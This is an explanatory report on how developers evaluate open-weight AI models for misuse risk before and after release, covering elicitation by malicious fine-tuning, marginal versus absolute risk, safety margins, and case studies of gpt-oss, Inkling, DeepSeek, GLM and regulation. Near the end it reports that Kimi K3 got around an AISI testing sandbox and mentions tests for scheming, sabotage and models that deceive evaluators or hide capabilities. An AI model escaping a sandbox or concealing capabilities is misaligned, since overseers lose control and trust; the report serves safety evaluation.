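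Evaluators need to check each provider's terms and ask for written permission. A pair test sends parts of a dangerous task to the provider's model, and a training test uses that model's answers to improve another company's model. A provider could reasonably object to either, and might suspend the evaluator's account halfway through the test. Attackers can ignore the terms or open new accounts, so an evaluator who follows the rules may test less than an attacker would try.

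The developer of an open-weight model may have to ask a direct competitor for permission to use its closed model in these tests. An independent evaluator or a government institute might get permission more easily, and could run the same tests for several developers. If no provider agrees, evaluators can use the strongest available open-weight model as the outside model and add a filter to imitate safeguards. This will probably underestimate what the models can do together if the best closed models are much more capable than the substitute.

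Getting the provider's permission can also affect the result if the provider exempts the evaluators' account from safeguards that ordinary customers face. The provider should apply its safeguards as usual and agree only not to close the account because of the test. It can record when it would have suspended an ordinary customer. An attack that needs 500 requests is less worrying if the provider would have stopped it after 20, although an attacker with several accounts could continue.

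Evaluators should record the outside model's exact version, settings and safeguards, the date of the test, and every request and answer. Providers can change or withdraw a closed model, so it may be impossible to repeat the test later. Evaluators can also use these records to see why a pair of models failed. The outside model may have refused or given a wrong answer, or the open model may have asked for the wrong thing or misused a correct answer. If most failures come from the outside model's wrong answers, a better outside model will probably raise the score without any change to the open one.

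These records need strong protection because the record of a successful run may work as instructions for repeating it. A public report can name the models and give the type of task, the scores and the number of refusals without including the requests.

### Retesting when outside models change

The result of a pair test can go out of date soon after release. Starting from the same weights, Llama 3.3 70B recovered almost twice as much of the gap when it was trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is in use, because each new model can be combined with all the existing ones.

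Formal guidance hasn't fully addressed this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for retesting after material changes in training data, post-training, model architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, or release method. These are all changes to the developer's own model or release, and the list doesn't include the arrival of a more capable model from another company. The framework does, however, call for periodic review of whether the overall growth in capabilities warrants a different release threshold.

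A developer could add its own triggers for repeating the four-way comparison, such as a closed model clearly outperforming the one in the last test, a provider weakening its safeguards, or a stronger open model appearing. In the last case, the developer's model may add less to the danger than it did at release, because misusers have a better alternative.

Retesting an open model together with a new closed model can show the closed model's provider that its model makes the open one more dangerous. The provider can then adjust its safeguards before launch. Retesting can't undo the open model's release, but it gives the open model's developer better evidence for its next one.

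Evaluators can get some of this warning before release by pairing the open model with several generations of outside models. Kaunismaa and colleagues did this with successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the gain rose with each new release in both families. Suppose a new open model scores 30% when paired with a closed model from a year ago, 37% with one from six months ago and 45% with the latest. The 45% applies only at the time of the test, and the developer should expect a higher score within months. Three scores are too few for a precise forecast, but the trend is a reason to leave a larger safety margin than the latest score alone would suggest.

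## Turning the results into a release decision

After testing, a developer has scores for the strongest version of its model that the evaluators could make, and has to choose what to compare those scores with. Comparing them with a fixed level of danger measures absolute risk, while comparing them with what people can already do measures marginal risk. The two assessments can conflict. A dangerous model adds little risk if an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face, and a model can be much more capable than other open models but still far too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

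### How to assess marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step framework for marginal risk, illustrated here with a model that can attack web browsers.

| Step | What the developer has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how | Criminals turn published security fixes into attacks on people who haven't updated |
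| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | How often attackers already do this by hand or with other tools |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Automatic updates and browser sandboxes |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How much more attackers can do with the open model | Success rates with the new model, with existing models and with ordinary tools |
| Ease of defending against new risks | Whether defenders can adapt | Whether browser makers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them |
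| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the assessment wrong | Whether success against past versions predicts success against future ones |

Capability tests mainly supply evidence for the fourth step. A developer with only test scores doesn't know how much harm attackers already cause or how quickly defenders could respond.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. They found little evidence that open models added to the risk of automated hacking, but more evidence that they added to the risk of sexual images made of people without their consent. Two years later, GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show how quickly the finding about hacking could go out of date.

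The main argument for the marginal test is that withholding a model prevents harm only if misusers have no good substitute. If they have one, the developer gives up the benefits of release and gets little safety in return. Those benefits can be large. Researchers can study the model directly, companies can adapt it and keep their data private, and defenders can use it to find flaws in their own software.

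How much a release adds depends on which other models count as substitutes. A stronger closed model isn't a full substitute, because its provider can monitor and block users. An open model that trails the closed frontier by a wide margin may therefore still add a lot for someone who needs privacy or wants to remove refusals. A rival's promised open model doesn't count until it is published. If every developer counted its rivals' plans, each could use them to justify its own release.

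OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues say this is because OpenAI has no meaningful way to intervene after publishing weights. This makes some sense, since a developer that can't rely on its safeguards is left asking how much risk the release adds. But the lack of control is also a reason to look harder at absolute risk, because the developer can't correct a mistake.

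### How small steps add up

Each release in a series can pass the marginal test even though together they raise the capabilities of open models to a dangerous level. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60, the best open model scores 40, and developers release any model that improves on the best existing one by less than 5 points. Five successive releases that each add 4 points would all follow this rule, and the fifth would reach the threshold.

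Measurement error makes this harder to notice. With 100 tasks, a difference of 4 points between two models is well within the margin of error, so each developer could truthfully report no significant increase. The fifth model would still be 20 points better than the starting model.

OpenAI accepts this objection. Wallace and colleagues judge the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" even if no single release adds much risk. They also expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

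One remedy is to measure each new model against the best open model as of a fixed date and limit the total increase since then. This reveals the 20-point rise, but the developer still has to decide how much of a rise is too much, which is the same problem as setting an absolute threshold. It seems simpler to set the threshold directly and use the marginal test alongside it.

The table gives one way to combine them. "Safe distance" means that the model is below the threshold by more than the safety margin.

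| | The release adds little | The release adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance from the threshold | Publish | Publish in stages, and check whether a gain this large was expected |
| Too close to the threshold, or above it | Withhold by default, and check that the supposed substitute is really as capable | Withhold |

The bottom-left case is the hardest. Releasing a second dangerous model may add risk even when an equally capable one is already available. The second model may be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better at a step where the first one fails, and it gives other developers a new starting point. Supporters of the marginal test will say that withholding it achieves nothing, which may be nearly true for a single attacker on the day of release. The developer should have to show that the added risks don't matter, which will require more evidence than test scores.

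### When one model gets more testing than the others

A marginal test compares two models, so its result can be misleading if evaluators try harder with one of them. OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models used for comparison.

| | Without extra effort | After fine-tuning and better tools |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 50 | 60 |
| Best existing open model | 48 | 57 |

With equal effort on both, the new model adds 3 points. If evaluators improve only the new model, they compare 60 with 48 and find a 12-point increase. That is 9 points too high, because the existing model would have gained 9 points from the same work.

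OpenAI's estimate is probably too high for this reason. A fairer comparison would probably have shown an even smaller advantage in biology, which makes OpenAI's finding that the advantage is small more convincing.

OpenAI compared the released gpt-oss with its rivals. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much an open model could gain from browsing. On TroubleshootingBench, however, which is based on unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models even before malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuning can't explain that result, so the release probably did add to what open models could already do on this skill.

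The error is reversed if evaluators put less work into the new model. In the invented example, evaluators who improved only the existing model would compare 50 with 57 and conclude that the new model was 7 points behind. They would approve the release because it seemed to add nothing, when it adds 3 points. A small company might make this error without intending to deceive anyone, by running its own model once with default settings and comparing the result with scores that its rivals published after months of tuning.

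An overestimate may lead a developer to withhold a harmless model, which is a loss, but the developer can still release it later. An underestimate can lead it to publish a dangerous one. So if equal effort is impossible, the developer should put more into its own model.

Neglecting the rivals does mislead readers about absolute risk, though. In the example, open models are already at 57, only 3 points below a threshold of 60, but other developers who read the report would think they had 12 points to spare.

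### Why the result has to hold for years

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that releases them is making a judgement about every version people will produce for as long as the model is worth using, including versions improved by techniques nobody has invented yet.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute the original model would have needed to improve by the same amount. The paper uses this measure to compare techniques applied after a model's main training, which it sorts into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data.

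In symbols, let P(C) be the score of a model trained with compute C, and let P<sub>T</sub>(C) be its score after someone applies technique T. The compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

P(kC) = P<sub>T</sub>(C)

Suppose a model took 2 million GPU-hours to train, and the developer estimates that a similar model would reach the danger threshold at 8 million, or 4 times the compute. A year after release, somebody invents a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. With it, the old model performs like one trained for 10 million GPU-hours, which is past the threshold.

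The same example looks less alarming when expressed in test scores. If each doubling of training compute adds 3 points, a fourfold increase adds 6 points and a fivefold increase adds about 7. With a threshold of 60, the model scored 54 at release, and the new technique raises its score to 61. A developer might well have considered the 6-point gap at release comfortable.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Techniques that involved fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. In the example, that is under 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. Training a model for 8 million GPU-hours would cost $20 million at the same rate.

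These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The survey used published results rather than new experiments, and the models it covered were much less capable than today's. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their products. If a model can already reason at length and use tools, a user can't get the same gain by adding those skills again. The benefit also depends on the task, so a technique that gives a fivefold gain in mathematics may give none in virology.

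More recent results suggest that large gains are still possible, although they don't measure those gains in training compute. Z.ai attributes the improvement in hacking from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 entirely to post-training, and an outside group with enough skill and data might do something similar with published weights. But OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training hardly helped gpt-oss, so a developer can't assume that one factor applies to every model.

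Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months. This suggests how long a decision to withhold a model might matter, though the estimate is for new models and doesn't directly measure how far an old one can improve. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the threshold in the example would fall from 8 million GPU-hours to 2 million in 16 months. Another company could then cross the threshold by training a new model with the same amount of compute as the original took.

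The gap between open and closed models is a second indication. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months for cyber capability. If that gap holds, withholding a leading open model may delay wide access to its hacking skills by only a few months, unless other developers hold back too. AISI didn't measure the gap in biology. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, so if the gap there were also seven months, open models would have caught up with that model by February 2026.

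While other developers keep publishing better open models, it is reasonable to require a result to hold only until the next one appears, since few people will spend money improving an obsolete model. But if all developers stop at the same threshold, a model just below it could remain the best one available for years, and anyone who wanted to cross the threshold would start from that model.

### Setting the safety margin

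One simple way to apply a safety margin is to publish only if

measured score + measurement error + gain the evaluators missed + later gain < threshold

Suppose the strongest tested version scores 46 and the threshold is 60. The measurement error is 5 points, the evaluators think a better fine-tuning run might have added 4, and the developer allows 7 for later techniques. Adding these to the score gives 62, so the model fails even though it scored below the threshold.

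Adding everything up like this is cautious, because the measurement error could just as easily have made the score too high. But the other two terms can only raise the model's capability, so they don't cancel out as random errors do.

More thorough testing reduces the margin a developer needs to leave for later gains. If evaluators have already tried a technique, the measured score includes its effect, so the margin doesn't need to cover it. A developer that tests only the released model has to allow for fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and outside models, and will almost certainly have to guess how much. A thorough evaluation can therefore support a decision to release a model as well as a decision to withhold it.

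The allowance for later gains will always be partly a guess, but the developer can make it less arbitrary by looking at how much users improved its previous open model in the year after release. It should record the allowance and the reasons for it before seeing the test results, as it does with the threshold.

### The gpt-oss decision

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 after asking both questions. On absolute risk, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On marginal risk, the model added little to what other open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say that these findings contributed to the decision. The findings weren't the only basis for it, because OpenAI also considers threat models and available safeguards.

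The study covered two of the three areas in OpenAI's framework for severe risks. It left out self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research, because OpenAI thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and that a little more fine-tuning wouldn't change that.

The argument about absolute risk shows that gpt-oss is below the High threshold, if gpt-oss is below o3 and o3 is below High, but not by how much. METR described o3 as close to the threshold in biology, so a technique that raised gpt-oss slightly above o3 might have been enough to cross it. OpenAI published no safety margin, and readers can't tell whether it allowed for techniques that users might invent later.

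OpenAI's decision still rests on better evidence than earlier release decisions did. The company tried to make the model dangerous, reported where it had succeeded, and let outsiders criticise the method. Its marginal finding is stronger than its absolute finding because the known bias works against the marginal conclusion, while the absolute finding depends on a threshold that nobody outside the company could check.

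### The Inkling decision

Thinking Machines released Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in July 2026. The company relied mainly on the marginal test because neither model was among the most capable. Thinking Machines says that showing a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether harmful skills would be easier to use because Inkling can handle images and audio or is easy to customise. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for such questions, but benchmark scores tend not to capture them.

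The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and its practical use, direct requests for harmful material, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities.
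- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

This is a wider range of testers than OpenAI had for gpt-oss, but only one of the four tested the weapons and hacking skills that matter most in deciding whether to publish weights.

The helpful-only versions of both models did no better than existing open models on dangerous tasks. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it didn't fine-tune the models to make them better at biology or hacking.

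If fine-tuning would improve Inkling and its rivals by similar amounts, leaving it out of the tests has little effect on the difference between them, and the marginal conclusion may well be right. Inkling's absolute level of capability after fine-tuning would still be unknown. There is also some reason to doubt that the gains would be equal, since Thinking Machines promotes Inkling as a model for people to customise. If fine-tuning improves Inkling more than its rivals, the company's tests would not show the difference.

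The decision is open to the objection about small steps. Thinking Machines argues that people can already download models at least as strong as Inkling and that defenders already have to deal with them. The next developer could make the same argument and count Inkling among those models. Thinking Machines published no absolute threshold at which this argument would stop justifying a release, though it says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

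### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of some of the most popular open-weight models, published a policy for future releases on 3 December 2026. The document summarized what DeepSeek called an internal framework, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The document was gone from the company's website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the news site 观察者网 (Guancha). That account relies on copies that social media users had saved and gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still intends to follow the policy.

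The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It treats publishing weights and offering a model online as separate decisions, so approval for the website doesn't carry over to the weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). DeepSeek sorts models into three levels by comparing them with others in each risk area. The table combines accounts from 观察者网 and the Chinese technology site IT之家.

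| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations and explicit approval, with staged release as an option |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek must record internally |

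A red-line analysis compares the remaining risk with a level the company considers unacceptable. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek took its approach from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines across the four areas. The analysis covers where people would use the model, who might cause harm and which capabilities would enable it.

Combining the relative levels with absolute red lines is sensible. A model that would raise the open frontier needs a red-line analysis even if the step is tiny, so DeepSeek can't avoid the absolute test by making a series of small releases. It skips the analysis only for models that are weaker than something people can already download.

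Under the relative part, a model's level can fall even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model scores 70 when the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 68. It is L3, and DeepSeek needs a documented margin to publish it. A year later, other companies have raised the best open score to 75 and the best closed score to 90. The model is now L1 and needs no red-line analysis, regardless of what it enables someone to do. If those companies had no red lines of their own, nobody will have applied an absolute test.

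The levels also depend heavily on equal testing effort. A model that DeepSeek tested carelessly could be placed in L1 when it belongs in L2, and would then not get the analysis that might have revealed the mistake.

观察者网 and Exame report that DeepSeek will switch off its online service's safety filters when testing every model it plans to publish, while IT之家 mentions tests without guardrails only for L2. In either case, switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Unless DeepSeek also removes those refusals and tries malicious fine-tuning, its tests will cover the model as released but not what it can do after users modify it.

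DeepSeek is the only one of the three developers that formally requires a safety margin before publishing weights. It records the margin internally and has not published its size, and nobody outside the company has to agree that it is large enough. The red lines rest on expert judgement that DeepSeek expects to revise, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, a Ukrainian report based on the *Wall Street Journal*. An ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product, oversees the policy and can invite outside experts when it sees a need.

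The three cases differ most in what they leave unproven.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Absolute and marginal risk | Marginal risk | Marginal risk sets the level, and absolute risk decides L3 releases |
| Strongest modification tested | Refusals removed and skills added | Refusals removed | Service filters switched off |
| Outside involvement | Review of the method, and tests by SecureBio | Tests by four organisations | Outside experts when the committee invites them |
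| Safety margin | None published | None published | Required for L3, but not published |

The DeepSeek column describes a promise, while the other two describe tests that took place. A developer could improve on all three by combining OpenAI's fine-tuning, Thinking Machines' range of testers and DeepSeek's required margin, and publishing the size of the margin.

### Options short of publishing the weights

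If a model fails the test, the developer still has several ways to offer some of its benefits without giving up control. Exame quotes DeepSeek's view that the decision is usually about the channel and conditions for releasing a model, and rarely about whether to release it.

**Staged access.** The developer can start with a small group of users, then open the model to the public through a monitored service, and publish the weights last. Thinking Machines suggests giving defenders access first, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first gave to a group of trusted organisations. The stages have to be short enough for the defenders' lessons to stay relevant, and each stage gives more people a chance to misuse the model.

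Monitored use can reveal kinds of misuse that evaluators hadn't thought of. It reveals less about careful attackers, who matter most, because they will avoid a service that keeps records and wait for the weights. A trial period with little observed misuse is therefore weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe. Thinking Machines says a staged release need not end with open weights, but it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. It plans to publish criteria and stop conditions.

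**Hosted fine-tuning.** A developer can offer customers the kind of fine-tuning service that evaluators use before a release. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets customers use their own data, loss functions and training loops. The company argues that this provides most of the benefits of openness, and that the risk is higher than for an ordinary online service but lower than for published weights, because the provider keeps control of the service.

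Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in that argument, but the difference in control is real. Users would also face real losses, since a hospital would have to send its data to another company, and a customer could lose access to a model it had spent months adapting. Misuse is still possible because some harmful training data looks harmless. The developer can reduce this risk by offering the most flexible kinds of training only to people it has vetted, such as security teams that want to build tools for finding flaws.

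The developer can publish **a reduced model**, either a smaller one or one with weaker dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's policy lets it replace a version or remove dangerous capabilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with weaker offensive cyber skills, according to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

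How well this works depends on how the developer reduces the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning quickly restored most of the knowledge that some unlearning methods had suppressed, while the effects of filtering the data before training lasted longer. Hacking is difficult for either method because it relies on the same programming skill that makes a model useful. The developer should treat the reduced version as a new model and try to restore the removed capabilities using fine-tuning, search and outside models. If the developer can do this with little money or effort, the reduction gives little protection.

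**Delaying the release** gives evaluators time to finish their tests and defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines points out that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. To reduce the hacking risk, the developer could use the model to find flaws in widely used software and hold back the weights until the fixes have reached users. Most biological risks have no equivalent fix, so a delay of a few months would probably help less with them.

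Delaying a release can also make a model's risk appear to improve in a misleading way, because its marginal risk falls as soon as a competitor publishes a stronger model, even if defenders are no better prepared. A developer that postpones a release should therefore write down what has to change first, such as the share of users who have installed a fix or the result of a particular test, and repeat the absolute test before publishing.

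## What developers do and what rules require

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek have each published some account of how they decide whether to release weights. Most developers of open-weight models seem to do much less. Paskov and colleagues reviewed evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models (groups of related models, such as the two sizes of gpt-oss) from January 2025 to April 2026. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) for such models. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

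The one family seems most likely to be gpt-oss, because OpenAI published its fine-tuning tests and had METR and others review the method. This is a guess, since a developer could do one demanding test well and still miss another of the four approaches.

### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger count, limited to Chinese developers. It covered 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by launch day.

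Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The 857 releases comprised 741 product models and 116 research models. For each, the researchers recorded the date, the licence and whether the weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted numerical results and substantive findings about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that the company had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe.

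The 3.6% depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and thoroughly tested only the largest would score 12.5%, even though it had tested the one most likely to be dangerous. Companies also name their versions differently, and SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies. The count goes back to 2021, when models were far less capable, and many of the 857 may have been too weak to need a test for weapons or hacking skills.

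In another respect, the figure is generous, because SemiAnalysis counted even a refusal rate as a safety result. More importantly for open-weight releases, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US companies, so its count can't show whether Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

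### What missing results can prove

SemiAnalysis says that failing to find a result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. There are some hints of unpublished testing. DeepSeek states in its public documentation that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't mention the tests. This claim is unverified, so it is weak evidence.

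Other results are public but hard to use. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, reported safety tests on 15 models from three companies. CAICT has found serious risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous, so readers usually can't tell which models did badly.

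The more often developers publish the results of their tests, the more strongly a missing result suggests that a developer didn't test. Suppose 30% of developers test for dangerous capabilities and half of those publish the results. Of every 100 developers, 15 test and publish, 15 test without publishing, and 70 don't test. A developer that has published nothing then has an 18% chance of having tested (15 out of 85). If 90% of the developers that test publish their results, the chance falls to 4% (3 out of 73). Nobody knows the real publication rate, so counting published results doesn't give the share of developers that test.

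An unpublished test can still prevent a dangerous release if the developer acts on it. But outsiders can't check the method, and other developers can't use the result as a baseline for marginal risk.

Model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, could supply some of the missing information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines 500 model cards on Hugging Face and finds gaps in the safety information they give, including information about which earlier models a model is derived from, how its developer aligned it and how it behaves in practice. A company that builds on a downloaded model may therefore not know whether someone had already modified it to stop refusing harmful requests.

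The paper also argues that standard open-source licences suit these models poorly and may make it harder to enforce an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids. For instance, Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A stricter licence would do little to stop a criminal who downloads the model anonymously, but it could influence companies that adapt and redistribute it.

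### Testing by outsiders after release

When a developer publishes weights with few test results, outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found the model about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about level in cyber capability with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK government's AISI, which like CAISI used its own tests, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks.

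CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with. It seemed to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, but these tests used only jailbreak prompts. In its full report, CAISI adds that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are. The comparison with other Chinese models is therefore useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker with the weights could do.

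SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public interface. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the model as only a few months behind the best closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. Testing through the interface shows how the model behaves when Z.ai runs it, with any filters Z.ai has added. If the safeguards fail there, people can misuse the model without downloading the weights, but safeguards that hold are almost no evidence of how the downloaded model behaves. An outside tester who wants to imitate an attacker should therefore run the weights directly.

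For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the company Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself and gave it short technical tasks, attack scenarios with several stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. The model did best on the short tasks. It solved three that required several steps of exploitation, low-level debugging, and a change of approach after the first attempt failed. Self-hosting lets testers fine-tune the model and repeat the tests, which would give a better estimate of what a skilled user could achieve.

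Outsiders who test published weights avoid most of the access problems that evaluators face before release. They don't need the developer's permission, and they can keep their questions private and take as long as they like. They still need secure test environments. Researchers said that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got around one of AISI's testing sandboxes in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

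These tests come too late to stop the release, but defenders can still use the findings. Mozilla closed a flaw in Firefox after Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit it. The results can also inform the developer's decision about whether to release its next model. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 about five weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so Z.ai already had an outside warning that the earlier model would develop exploits.

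Z.ai was more careful the second time. On 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during that time and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

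Two weeks is about ten working days, half the time that the EU's code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations. The two weeks also came after Z.ai had announced the release date for the weights, so withholding them after a bad result would have meant reversing a public commitment. After this process, the model could still build the Firefox attacks that Epoch reported in October. A delay like this mainly gives defenders a short head start.

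### The EU's duties and voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Developers who publish a model under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

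The compute threshold is a rough guide to danger. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b using 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time, and each chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That comes to less than 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, so the model with the best-documented fine-tuning tests was probably below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for what later retraining could add with much less computing.

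The code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It calls for elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do, which for an open-weight model should mean fine-tuning it and removing its refusals. The code also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for open-weight models because few organisations have the staff and hardware for malicious fine-tuning.

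The Act does not specify how much testing a regulator can demand. Mougan and colleagues note that regulators have little guidance on when an evaluation is proportionate, so their rules may protect people too little or burden developers too much. An open release is a good reason to demand more testing.

### US guidance and the voluntary review

NIST's draft guide on misuse risk is voluntary. The US government has also set up a voluntary safety review for AI models but has disclosed little about it. In August 2026, MacCarthy wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. That would leave out Chinese models that many US companies use, as well as American models from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI.

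The review of closed models may be less voluntary than it sounds. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who describes a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for frontier models. If both accounts are right, the government looks hardest at closed models, which their developers can still patch or withdraw after release, and leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models reduce this gap, but an assessment that ends three weeks after release can't replace a pre-release review.

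### China's content tests and safety framework

China already requires tests before release. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that regulators held up some models for three to six months in 2023, when approval worked much like a licence. The process has since become more like registration, although companies still have to run and submit a large set of tests. The vast majority of the effort goes into showing that models avoid forbidden political and social content, so a developer may spend very little time testing whether its model can break into a computer network.

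China's main guidance on wider risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its previous version, 2.0, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covered, and showed growing concern about the abuse of open models. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that version 2.0 was not binding but could preview later standards and possibly regulations.

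Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The new version updates the classification of risks and recommends technical safeguards. Its list of risks includes models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or conceal their capabilities. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes a five-level system for grading risks and much more detailed guidance on agents, which should have their own identities, the fewest permissions they need and human approval for high-risk actions.

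Those controls work when a company runs the agent, but not when someone downloads the weights and builds an agent at home. The concern in the framework about hidden capabilities therefore matters more for open-weight models. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework creates no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

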